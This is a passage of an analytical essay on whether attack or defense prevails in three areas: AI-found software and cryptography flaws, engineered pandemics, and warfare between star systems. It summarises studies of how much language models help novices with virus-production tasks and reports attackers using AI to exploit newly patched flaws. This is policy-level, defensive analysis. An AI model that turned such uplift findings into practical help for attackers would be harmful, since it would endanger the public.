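Users then have to install the fix, and publishing it can help attackers. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to work backward from published fixes and find the flaws they correct. Users who update slowly may therefore be in more danger after a fix comes out than before.

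Attackers may sometimes find a flaw first. In October 2026 researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. OpenAI said that AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Governments and companies around the world took websites offline on October 21, the day the fixes came out (Scribner, *Black October*, 2026). But Amazon had recorded an attempted exploit on October 17 (EconoTimes, *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts*, 2026), and could not tell whether it would have worked. If it would have, even an owner who installed the fixes within an hour of their release had been exposed for four days.

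Faster exploits also change how long owners should test a fix before installing it. Suppose a week of testing removes a 5 percent chance of an outage that would do 10 units of damage, preventing 0.5 units of expected damage. If attackers usually need months to write an exploit, waiting that week might add only a 0.1 percent chance of a break-in that would do 100 units of damage. The delay then adds 0.1 units of expected damage, so the testing is worthwhile. If AI raises the added chance of a break-in to 2 percent, the delay adds 2 units, and the owner should install the fix immediately and accept that some systems will fail.

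The US National Security Agency (NSA) may have had such a failure on November 17, when an internal classified network went down. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said systems had failed to restart after staff patched them in response to the PHP alert. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes other outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them, and only the NSA's has a reported link to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said AI is still better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

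### The case for defense in the long run

A program that stops changing has a finite number of flaws, and each correct fix removes one permanently. Developers can also check new code with the best available model before releasing it, so many flaws never reach users. Anthropic expects this to lead eventually to much less hacking, though it also sells the tools for this work.

The best evidence that flaws can run out comes from curl, a program for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited in the world. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI scanners. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability in the code and raised four false alarms. Either curl has few flaws left or current models all miss the same ones, and only testing with a stronger model can show which. OpenBSD's developers also had reason to trust their code before the 27-year-old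 flaw was found.

Machine-checked software offers protection that doesn't depend on how thoroughly anyone has searched for flaws. Its developers specify precisely what the program must and must not do, then prove that the code meets the specification, and a computer checks every step of the proof. In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a proof for a system with 20 million lines would take some 46,000 person-years.

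AI could lower that cost a great deal, since it can already write long proofs for a computer to check. But a proof establishes only its formal statement. When Anthropic published AI-written proofs about cryptography in November 2026, the proof checker Lean confirmed that they proved their formal statements. However, Martin (2026) pointed out in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. The same problem can arise with software. If the developers of a bank's payment system forget to state that one customer may not read another's records, the system can pass every check and still leak them.

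### Encryption

Encryption has traditionally given defense a large advantage. Anyone trying to guess a 128-bit key faces about 3 × 10^38 possibilities, and each added bit doubles that number while adding very little work for the defender. Adding about 10 bits offsets a thousandfold increase in an attacker's computing power. The advantage would shrink if someone found a mathematical method that avoids most of the guessing.

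AI helped find several such methods in 2026. In July Anthropic published an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Halving a 128-bit key cuts the attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK was still a candidate for standardization, so finding the weakness then spared people from having to replace it later.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, found more efficient attacks on old 1024-bit keys for RSA, a long-established encryption and signature system. One attack forges signatures and the other factors the keys. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure, so owners of old systems could protect themselves by switching to longer keys.

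The weaknesses disclosed in December are harder to assess. On December 2 the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found such weaknesses, but they did not name the affected systems and said they would not publish their methods.

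Outside experts have had to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used form of cryptography, was "broken". Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack on it works better than it should, even if the attack is impractical. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA was also affected.

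Post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand future quantum computers, uses different mathematics, and the two AI companies say their discoveries do not affect the new standards. But Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, notes that all the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. A panel of cryptographers therefore recommends combining schemes built on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break them all. If two schemes each have an independent 5 percent chance of failing within a decade, the chance that both fail is 0.25 percent. The true risk is probably higher, because an AI system good enough at mathematics to break one may also be able to break the other.

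Replacing cryptography takes years even when a safer kind exists. Google plans that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will start rejecting website certificates that depend on certain P-256 keys. But Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found that 16 of the 19 root certificates that American phone companies rely on to verify caller ID also use P-256 and don't expire until 2035 or later. New cryptography also can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

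### Limits of the long-run case

Developers add new flaws as they write new code. If they release 20 serious flaws a year and each stays open for six months before users have installed a fix, about 10 are open at any time. Cutting that time to two weeks leaves fewer than one open on average. But if AI then lets developers write ten times as much code with the same rate of errors, the average rises to nearly 8. A restrained actor could keep its most important software small and change it rarely, which would be harder for a competitor that needs new features to keep growing.

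Attackers can also deceive people. In one case, a fraudster took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to try to get a $1.5 million transfer, which Mythos Preview helped the bank stop. Flawless banking software would not have been enough to stop the transfer, because the request appeared to come from the customer. If attackers learn to forge the signatures behind caller ID, such calls will be more convincing.

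Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its updates. About 18,000 customers had installed them, so updating promptly had made those customers less safe. Hardware is even harder to inspect than software, and a proof about software usually assumes that the chip running it works as described. A country that makes no chips can buy from several suppliers and compare how their products behave, but it still has to trust someone.

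### Actors without the strongest AI

Suppose defenders get a powerful new model 12 months before attackers have anything similar. An organization that needs three months to find and fix the flaws the model can detect, and to install those fixes, will finish nine months early. If it gets access only when the attackers do, it will be exposed for three months. If the attackers get the model first, even a fast defender is exposed.

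Anthropic has claimed that American developers lead Chinese ones by roughly twelve months, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. The exploit Google reported shows that attackers are already using AI to exploit flaws unknown to a program's developers. Glasswing gave its partners a head start, but IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes it as limited to a few major technology companies.

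Outsiders still benefit when those companies repair widely used software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and anyone who installs that version gets the fixes. A country's own tax system or missile software gets no such help, because the only outsiders who might be searching it for flaws are the country's enemies.

Access has widened since then. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its most capable models for qualified security professionals. But the company still decides who qualifies, and it has argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. A restrained actor outside that alliance cannot count on early access.

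It may also be the last to learn what the leaders have found. The AI companies took their December discoveries to the US government before telling the public. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany, an American ally with a capable cybersecurity agency, had spent the previous days examining rumors that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace weak systems before criminals can attack them, but it also lets any government that knows the details use them against others. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, and notes that only people with access to classified information can say.

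An actor that has fallen behind in AI can still do much to protect itself. The curl case suggests that older AI tools, used thoroughly, find most of the flaws a newer model would. A defender can also limit the damage from flaws it has missed by requiring a second proof of identity at login, keeping detailed logs and disconnecting machines that don't need a network. It can also stay able to run essential services by hand. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, workers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches manually.

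## Defending a population against engineered disease

People cannot stop breathing shared air the way an operator can disconnect a machine from an infected network. A pathogen (a virus or other microbe that causes disease) also copies itself, so a small release in one country can harm people on every continent.

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a 2025 summary of work at the research organization RAND, lists four advantages for the attacker. Pathogens spread faster than anyone can make and distribute vaccines. An attack might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while preparing for one costs billions. The attacker needs only one agent, but defenders face more than 1,500 known human pathogens and any variants someone might design. Attackers can also try again after failing. Defenders have more money and better laboratories, but this advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

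Taken at face value, those costs put k near one ten-thousandth, but this is the ratio for wrecking a society, not for taking its territory. It also assigns the whole cost of defense to a single attack, although the same defenses would work against every later attack and against natural disease.

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, is an early account of what a full defense would need. Esvelt expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a pandemic, although nobody then knew of a virus that would credibly cause a new one. He wanted governments to restrict the most dangerous information and materials while they built systems to detect new pathogens and block nearly all infections.

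### How much transmission a defender must block

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. If defensive measures block a fraction b of transmission, the number falls to R × (1 − b). The outbreak dies out once this is below 1, which happens when

b > 1 − 1/R.

For an agent with an R of 3, measures must block more than two thirds of transmission to make an outbreak shrink. The table shows the spread from one infected person over ten rounds of infection.

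| Transmission blocked | New infections per case | Expected cases in the tenth round | Expected total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 59,049 | grows until immunity slows it |
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | grows until immunity slows it |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.6 | almost 0 | 2.5 |

Several partial measures can together stop an outbreak that none of them would stop alone. If respirators block half of transmission, cleaner air blocks 30 percent of what is left and isolation blocks 20 percent of the remainder, then 28 percent gets through (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8), and R falls from 3 to 0.84, low enough for the outbreak to shrink. An agent as contagious as measles, with an R of around 15, would still spread quickly with these measures, because stopping it requires blocking more than 93 percent of transmission.

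Past the threshold, the attacker can no longer rely on the disease to keep spreading by itself. If 70 percent of transmission is blocked, introducing 1,000 cases leads to about 10,000 in total, and doubling the attack only doubles the harm. The defender's position improves sharply at this threshold, much as it does in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model once there are enough troops at every point on the border.

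### Detecting a new pathogen

Laboratories can use metagenomic sequencing to read all the genetic material in a sample and look for sequences that are becoming more common, without knowing in advance what they are looking for. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it would take to protect the United States from a pathogen that infects much of the population before anyone has symptoms. In its example, laboratories read 145 billion short genetic fragments a day from wastewater at ten major international airports, plus 16 million longer ones from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers.

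*The four pillars*, a biodefense plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, aims to detect any new pathogen by the time it has infected about 0.1 percent of people. If infections double every three days, half the population will have caught it 27 days later. By the plan's estimate, a first program would cost less than $100 million a year, and pilot projects have begun. But sequencing can reveal that a pathogen is spreading and still may not show how dangerous it is. HIV usually takes 8 to 10 years to cause severe symptoms, and it spread for decades before doctors discovered it. Governments would have to ask people to change their lives within those 27 days, possibly before anyone had died.

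### Respirators

*The four pillars* compares several kinds of equipment that protect against breathing in a pathogen.

| Equipment | Particles that get through | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | more than 10% | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 1–10% | $0.50–1 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 1% or less | $20–80 |
| Powered respirator | about 0.01% | $600–2,500 |

The plan favors the reusable respirator, which lasts six months on one set of filters and more than ten years in storage. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear respirators that let 1 percent of particles through, about one particle in 10,000 passes from one to the other. That holds only if the respirator also filters exhaled air, which many ordinary models don't do, so Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiling the kind that does.

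According to different estimates, 12 million to 45 million Americans would have to keep working outside their homes to prevent infrastructure from collapsing. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, or $200 million a year over a ten-year storage life. A small country could afford a stockpile proportional to its population. The plan's goal is to equip 30 million workers for less than $500 million, which would require a price below $17 per respirator. Some overseas manufacturers say they already sell respirators for under $5.

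The filtering figures apply to a respirator that fits and is being worn. Esvelt doubted that people would put up with existing designs, and called for powered respirators comfortable and even stylish enough to wear all day. People still have to take respirators off to eat and sleep, so they also need rooms with clean air.

### Clean indoor air

Engineers measure air cleaning in equivalent air changes per hour. One equivalent air change removes as much of the pathogen as replacing all the air in the room once. Patel and colleagues recommend equipment that provides 2.5 per hour in every vital workplace. If a room's ventilation already provides one per hour, adding 2.5 lowers the amount of pathogen in the air by about 70 percent, assuming the air is well mixed. The equipment gives less protection to two people talking face to face.

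Far-UVC lamps could help more at close range. They give off ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, which kills microbes, but the outer layer of skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb it before it reaches living cells. Esvelt reported that a small dose, well within safety limits, kills about 90 percent of the pathogens in air or on surfaces. He put the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square meters and said nobody had tested whether the lamps reduce the spread of disease among people.

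*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, which followed 635 residents of 12 Danish care homes for six months. The home with lamps only in its common rooms had 88 percent fewer infections needing hospital treatment than the ten homes without lamps, after adjustment for age. The home that also had lamps in residents' own rooms had only 31 percent fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. If the lamps had caused the larger difference, more lamps should have worked at least as well. The trial was not randomized, the home with the best result also cleaned its common rooms more often than most, and the lamps' manufacturer is among the authors' affiliations.

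A randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found a much smaller effect. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, lamps in the common areas of care homes made no significant difference on the main measure, though a secondary analysis found 12.2 percent fewer respiratory infections. Cutting transmission by that much would lower an R of 3 only to about 2.6. But residents could still infect one another in rooms without lamps, so the trial doesn't show what installing lamps throughout a building would do.

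Ultraviolet light can also produce ozone and fine particles indoors. In *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) set out to measure both in a small conference room. In preliminary readings from the Danish homes, ozone levels were too low for the instrument to detect.

Clean air has a big advantage over a stockpile because it is useful every winter. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017. If the lamps or filters prevent even a modest part of that loss, employers have a reason to install them even if they never consider an attack.

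### Vaccines

Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut this time to 100 days. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that even 100 days would be much too slow, because the omicron variant infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of first being sequenced.

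The other defenses largely determine whether a 100-day vaccine arrives in time. If infections double every three days, they double 33 times in 100 days, which would turn one case into more cases than there are people. If respirators and clean air stretch the doubling time to 30 days, infections grow only tenfold.

A vaccine made in advance would be better still. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) describes one that University of Cambridge scientists designed with AI to protect against many coronaviruses at once. In a first trial in healthy volunteers, it appeared safe and produced an immune response to several of them. Larger trials are needed to show whether it prevents illness, and an attacker could use a pathogen that isn't a coronavirus.

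### Which side AI helps more

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of AI's help to novices, which found little effect. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that stand in for producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. Only nine people in total completed them, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. An analysis pooling all the tasks suggested that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

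*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score for comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

The laboratory trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with current AI. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, which accounts for some of the failures. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This weakens the case, based on the two results, that a lack of hands-on skill would keep novices out. People with some training may be a greater concern anyway. *Artificial intelligence and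 biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with university-level biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

There is less evidence about how much AI helps defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced in May 2026 that vetted developers and public bodies, including CEPI, would get access to a model built for biology. The announcement lists partners and plans but no measured results. AI can shorten the time it takes to design a vaccine or a test, but people still have to run clinical trials, build factories and deliver doses. Defenders of software face a similar delay in installing fixes.

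### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, and in December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward making one, warned in *Science* against doing so. They thought it was probably at least a decade away from being possible. They mainly feared that immune systems, which recognize microbes partly by molecular shape, might largely fail to respond to mirror bacteria.

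The extreme case in *The four pillars* is a single organism that could kill people, animals and plants and might spread around the world within months. It could also persist in soil and dust. Keeping R below 1 would then not be enough, because people could catch the disease without meeting anyone who had it.

For a pathogen of this kind, Patel and colleagues consider suits that enclose the whole body and shelters with filtered air, kept at a slightly higher pressure than outside so that leaks blow outward. This work is at an early stage, and their main recommendation is to build prototypes and answer basic questions about how well such equipment works. Finland and Switzerland have shelter places for all their citizens, but those citizens are only about 0.2 percent of humanity, and the shelters work only while the food lasts. A restrained actor that declines to make a mirror bacterium is still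 at risk unless everyone else declines too.

### Whether one careful society can protect itself

New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners in March 2020 and went into lockdown within a week. By June it had eliminated Covid-19, and for most of the following 14 months its people lived with few restrictions at home. By the end of 2021, the disease had killed about 50 of New Zealand's 5 million people, or 10 per million, compared with roughly 2,500 per million in the United States.

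New Zealand's closed border still let the virus through. An outbreak began in Auckland in August 2020, and investigators never established how the virus had got in. The more contagious delta variant arrived a year later, and in October 2021 the government stopped trying to eliminate the virus. If a closed border has a 10 percent chance of letting a virus through each month, it has an 85 percent chance of failing at least once in 18 months, so a society also needs a way to stop transmission inside it. New Zealand used lockdowns. It also limited places in quarantine so tightly that many citizens could not get home, and a court later found that the system had unjustifiably restricted their right to return.

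New Zealand's border closure worked because it gave people time to get vaccinated before the virus spread widely. The country imported its vaccine, its fuel and much of its medicine. In a pandemic deadly enough to shut foreign factories, a closed border would protect people from the disease, but they would run short of nearly everything else. Esvelt recommends that countries stockpile the parts needed to keep food, water and power flowing. New Zealand was also surrounded by ocean and faced a virus that nobody was trying to bring in, whereas an attacker could release a pathogen inside the border.

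A careful society therefore has a selfish reason to pay for defenses elsewhere. Sequencing pathogens at a foreign airport can give it several more weeks of warning, and an outbreak that ends abroad never reaches its border. Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, says the world still lacks a predictable way to pay for deploying vaccines and treatments at the scale an engineered pandemic would require.

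### Deterring an attacker nobody can identify

Identifying the attacker is especially hard with disease, which can spread for weeks before anyone suspects an attack. Suppose a victim threatens to inflict 100 units of damage, has a 20 percent chance of identifying the attacker, and would then retaliate half the time. The attacker should expect to lose only 10 units. A rival could also frame someone. The Hoover Institution describes a scenario in which a state fabricates evidence of a biological attack and uses it to justify sanctions or war. An actor with scruples would want strong proof before retaliating, which further weakens its threat.

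A pandemic can infect the attacker's own people whether or not anyone identifies the attacker. If the attacker would lose 60 from the disease spreading to its own population and expects to lose 10 from retaliation, the disease is a far stronger deterrent. Esvelt argues for this reason that pandemic agents are nearly useless to powerful states, though the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program anyway. This deterrent weakens if a state can protect its own population first. Secretly vaccinating everyone would look like preparation for an attack, and even a sincerely defensive program of respirators and shelters might worry neighboring states. A restrained actor can reduce that suspicion by sharing its vaccines and designs, which also makes outbreaks abroad less likely to reach it.

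Esvelt thinks threats can deter states and, to some extent, extremists with political demands, but not people who want mass death for its own sake. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist and started a biological weapons program in 1990. Yet hardly anyone has used biological weapons, and CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds no good explanation for this. Technical barriers seem low and deterrence weak, so the taboo against such weapons may be stronger than people assume, though it gives little protection against the few who reject it.

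Deterrence by denial can still work on them. Someone who wants to kill millions has much less reason to release a pathogen in a country where each introduced case would lead to only about ten cases. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, takes its title from a similar idea.

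## Attack and defense between star systems and galaxies

Millidge argues that defense has the advantage in space, mainly because distance can give a defender thousands or even millions of years' warning. By comparison, distance gives a careful society a few weeks' warning of a pathogen at best. Millidge imagines a war between two civilizations, one filling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each uses the energy of its whole galaxy, and nothing travels faster than light. Andromeda is close as galaxies go, so he thinks this example favors the attacker more than most would.

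The attacker would first spend millions of years mapping its target. It would then use lasers and projectiles to hit everything it had found at the same time, launching the projectiles first because they are slower. It would have to keep firing blind, because it could not see what its lasers had done until 5 million years after firing them. Once the defenses were weak enough, it would send small machines that could use the wreckage to copy themselves, build their own lasers and attack from inside the galaxy.

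### Lasers

Millidge supposes that the attacker could focus about 10^35 watts on a spot with a radius of a few hundred kilometers. Breaking up the Earth takes roughly 10^32 joules, so the beam would need about a millisecond. (He says ten microseconds, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) The victims would get no warning, because no signal could outrun the beam.

Focusing it is harder than he suggests. Light spreads out as it travels, and it spreads less if it leaves from a wider mirror or array of lasers:

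radius of the spot = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of the array.

The array must be about 48 million kilometers wide, or 0.3 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), to focus green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometers onto a 300-kilometer radius in Andromeda. Millidge thought that thousands of kilometers would be enough, but an array 3,000 kilometers wide would spread the beam to a radius of nearly 5 million kilometers. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of his physics, identifies this error but gives a required width thousands of times larger than its own formula produces.

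A planet would be vulnerable despite the mistake. A solid disk 0.3 AU wide has less than 1 percent of the area of a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, so a civilization that can build such swarms can probably build the disk. Even the badly focused beam would put about one part in 570,000 of its power on the Earth, enough to break it up in around ten minutes. The critique also objects that lasers scattered across a galaxy cannot coordinate during a battle, because signals between them take up to 100,000 years. This delay would stop them from reacting to events together, but a first strike needs only a schedule agreed in advance.

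The attacker's main difficulty is that it must aim using information 5 million years old, but stars and planets move predictably enough for it to hit them anyway. Millidge therefore thinks humanity is extremely vulnerable and would remain so while building its first Dyson swarm. He is somewhat reassured that nobody has destroyed life on Earth, even though it has been visible from afar for hundreds of millions of years.

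A habitat that moves at random is much harder to hit. Suppose a habitat in open space changes its speed by 1 meter per second just after the light that the attacker sees has left it. When the beam arrives, the habitat could be anywhere within about 1,000 AU of where the attacker expects it. A 10^35-watt beam spread over that whole region would still be some 900 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. If the habitat changes its speed by 30 meters per second, the beam has to cover a larger region and is no brighter than sunlight, and at 100 meters per second it is a tenth as bright. Millidge's claim that a wide beam would only warm its targets therefore holds if habitats change speed by tens of meters per second, which is very little over millions of years.

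One of his other suggestions, sheltering important machinery behind black holes, doesn't work. As noted in the critique, a black hole's gravity bends light around it and concentrates it on the far side, so a habitat there might receive more of the beam than one out in the open.

### Projectiles

A projectile can correct its aim in flight. It could survey the defender's galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of its journey and then steer into a habitat that no laser could have hit. Spreading the habitats out doesn't hide them, because they give off the same total heat however they are arranged. The projectile needs no warhead, because at 90 percent of the speed of light each kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to 28 megatons of TNT.

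The defender can see it coming, though. If someone spots the projectile d light-years away, and it travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, the warning in years is

d × (1/v − 1).

If an attacker in Andromeda launches a weapon at 0.9 of the speed of light, a defender here that sees the launch has about 280,000 years of warning. At 0.99 of the speed of light, the defender has only about 25,000 years. The faster launch cuts the warning time by a factor of eleven but takes less than five times as much energy. This supports a reader's objection to the futures researcher Anders Sandberg's argument that distance protects defenders. The reader objected that very fast weapons would be impossible to see coming.

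Dust limits how fast an attacker can send a weapon. At 0.9 of the speed of light, a grain weighing a millionth of a gram hits with the energy of 28 kilograms of TNT. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) calculates that dust on the way to the nearest star system could melt and crater a fast probe's surface. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that beyond a certain speed no shield made of ordinary matter would hold, because the bonds between its atoms are too weak. Defenders could scatter more dust along the likely routes, as Millidge suggests. A solid slug can still be deadly after losing much of its surface, but a weapon that loses its sensors or thrusters can no longer follow a moving target.

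The defender has to disable a projectile's steering as well as nudge it off course, because otherwise the projectile could correct its path. According to the critique, even the nudge would take a lot of energy, about 10^20 joules to move a million-ton projectile 100 kilometers aside. But that projectile carries about 1.2 × 10^26 joules, so by the critique's figures the attacker uses more than a million times as much energy as the defender.

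The same example gives the defender too much time by allowing 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile takes to cross a light-hour. The light that reveals the projectile takes 3,600 of those seconds to reach the target, and about half of the remaining 400 pass before the defender's laser reaches the projectile. That leaves about 200 seconds, so the push has to be about 20 times as strong. The attacker still uses tens of thousands of times as much energy as the defender.

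The number of targets, rather than energy, may be what limits the defender. The attacker could split the million tons into a billion one-kilogram pieces, each able to steer and each as destructive as a very large nuclear weapon. With 200 seconds left, the defender would have to handle 5 million of them per second. Millidge thinks one large laser installation might manage up to thousands per second. At 1,000 per second each, the defender would need about 5,000 installations within range. If it had spotted the pieces decades earlier, a few installations might be enough. The cost ratio is therefore enormous for a defender whose sensors work but could fall below 1 if they fail, so Millidge's attacker targets the sensors early.

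### Invasion fleets

An attacker must slow down to take over a galaxy, but not to destroy its industry. A rocket with an exhaust speed of 10% of the speed of light would need about 2.5 million kilograms of fuel to stop one kilogram traveling at 90% of the speed of light. A fleet slowing down this way would also point its exhaust at the defenders for thousands of years, which could warn them of the attack.

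The critique replies that a ship could brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail to drag against the thin gas between galaxies, which removes most of the burden of stopping. Millidge had considered such sails and thinks the drag would make them glow in every direction. Readers of Wiblin's presentation suggested that a light sail or a very narrow beam might be harder to see, but nobody has shown how visible either would be. Even after stopping, an invading force must fight a civilization with its factories nearby, while its own reinforcements are millions of years away. Invasion therefore looks hopeless unless a long bombardment has already wrecked the defender's industry.

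### Why efficient structures are soft targets

The online commenter who argued that defense would probably have the advantage in space also raised a major objection, which is that the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge attacks. A defender that had to give them up to stay safe would lose a lot.

The collectors in a Dyson swarm, for example, surround a star on all sides, so their orbits have to fit together closely. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated that if the orbits around a Sun-like star became completely random, each collector would typically collide with another within about two months. But every collision would throw out fragments fast enough to shatter other collectors, and this chain of collisions could grind down the whole swarm in a little over two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026), a paper on what alien structures might leave behind, likewise concludes that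 such a swarm "would immediately self-destruct" if nobody were steering it.

Builders can prevent collisions in a swarm by choosing orbits that don't cross and correcting them constantly. But the orbits are then predictable, and the random movements that protect a lone habitat would cause crashes. An attacker might also need to destroy only the guidance systems, because collisions would then destroy the rest of the swarm. Lacki was not writing about war, and a swarm that lost only some of its guidance would presumably break up more slowly than his figures suggest.

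In Millidge's account, a defender stops using swarms for anything it can't do without. It draws the hydrogen out of its stars and divides it among billions of habitats, each with a fusion reactor and enough fuel for billions of years. It keeps spare factories cold and switched off on obscure orbits, where enemy telescopes are unlikely to find them. It also has to think more slowly, because signals take longer to cross a mind spread over a large region. A laser strike gives no warning, so the defender can't wait for a threat before dispersing. A peaceful civilization therefore has to accept these burdens even if nobody ever attacks it.

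Whether Millidge's defense suits a restrained actor depends on its costs, which he doesn't estimate beyond calling mobility "somewhat expensive". A restrained actor can probably bear dispersal if it costs a tenth of a civilization's output. At nine-tenths, the lasers that deflect projectiles would be a small part of the total cost.

### First strikes and anonymous attackers

Gwern's essay *Colder Wars* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Millidge's, that civilizations in space would almost certainly strike first. First strikes are tempting when attacks can come from every direction, devastate whatever they hit, defeat any defense and leave no time to respond. The essay argues that war in space fits this description even better than nuclear war. An attacker could enter the outer solar system unnoticed and send comets toward the inner planets, or accelerate a large body toward them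 from another star.

The biggest of these weapons would be hard to build in secret. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to half the speed of light would take the Sun's entire energy output for about 25,000 years, and according to the essay, the target might notice. Accelerating a comet the size of Halley's to the same speed would take only two or three hours of the Sun's output.

Gwern argues that blowing up an incoming body achieves little, because the pieces keep heading for the target with the same energy. A defender can push the body aside instead. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a study of asteroids and comets as weapons, argues that this gives the defender an advantage, because the attacker must put the body on one exact path, while the defender can push it onto any other. Natural bodies are also slow. A comet falling from 40 AU takes around 45 years to reach the Earth,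 and a nudge of 2 centimeters per second ten years before impact would make it miss.

Gwern answers that the attacker could bury a laser in the comet and shoot at anything sent to move it. The attack could succeed even if the comet's weapons lost every exchange, as long as they held out until impact. Gwern doesn't claim to know who would win, but is "not optimistic" about the defender.

The essay is more persuasive about the difficulty of identifying an attacker. Investigators can trace a nuclear explosion to a country from its fallout, and a laser beam points back toward its source, but a comet from the victim's own outer system carries no sign of who moved it. An attacker could also steal a comet from a neighbor and let the neighbor take the blame. A civilization might hide a fleet in deep space to avenge it if signals from home stopped, but the fleet would not know whom to attack. As with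 engineered disease, this uncertainty makes punishment a weaker deterrent but leaves denial as useful as before.

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, argues that a rational civilization would avoid an unprovoked attack because it could never be sure of destroying everything that might strike back. Accidental retaliation is also less likely between stars than on Earth. Weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, so a civilization can spend a few more years checking what happened and doesn't need to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. Nautilus's popular account of Korhonen's argument adds that neighboring civilizations might see the attack and retaliate too. Retaliation by either the victim or its neighbors depends on identifying the attacker.

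Korhonen thinks the most dangerous civilization may be one that stays in a single star system but can send probes to others. One successful attack could destroy all of it, and it knows little about its neighbors' intentions, so it has more reason than a widespread civilization to strike first. Neighbors who reason this way may fear it even if it stays home because it is peaceful.

### Unequal sides and unknown physics

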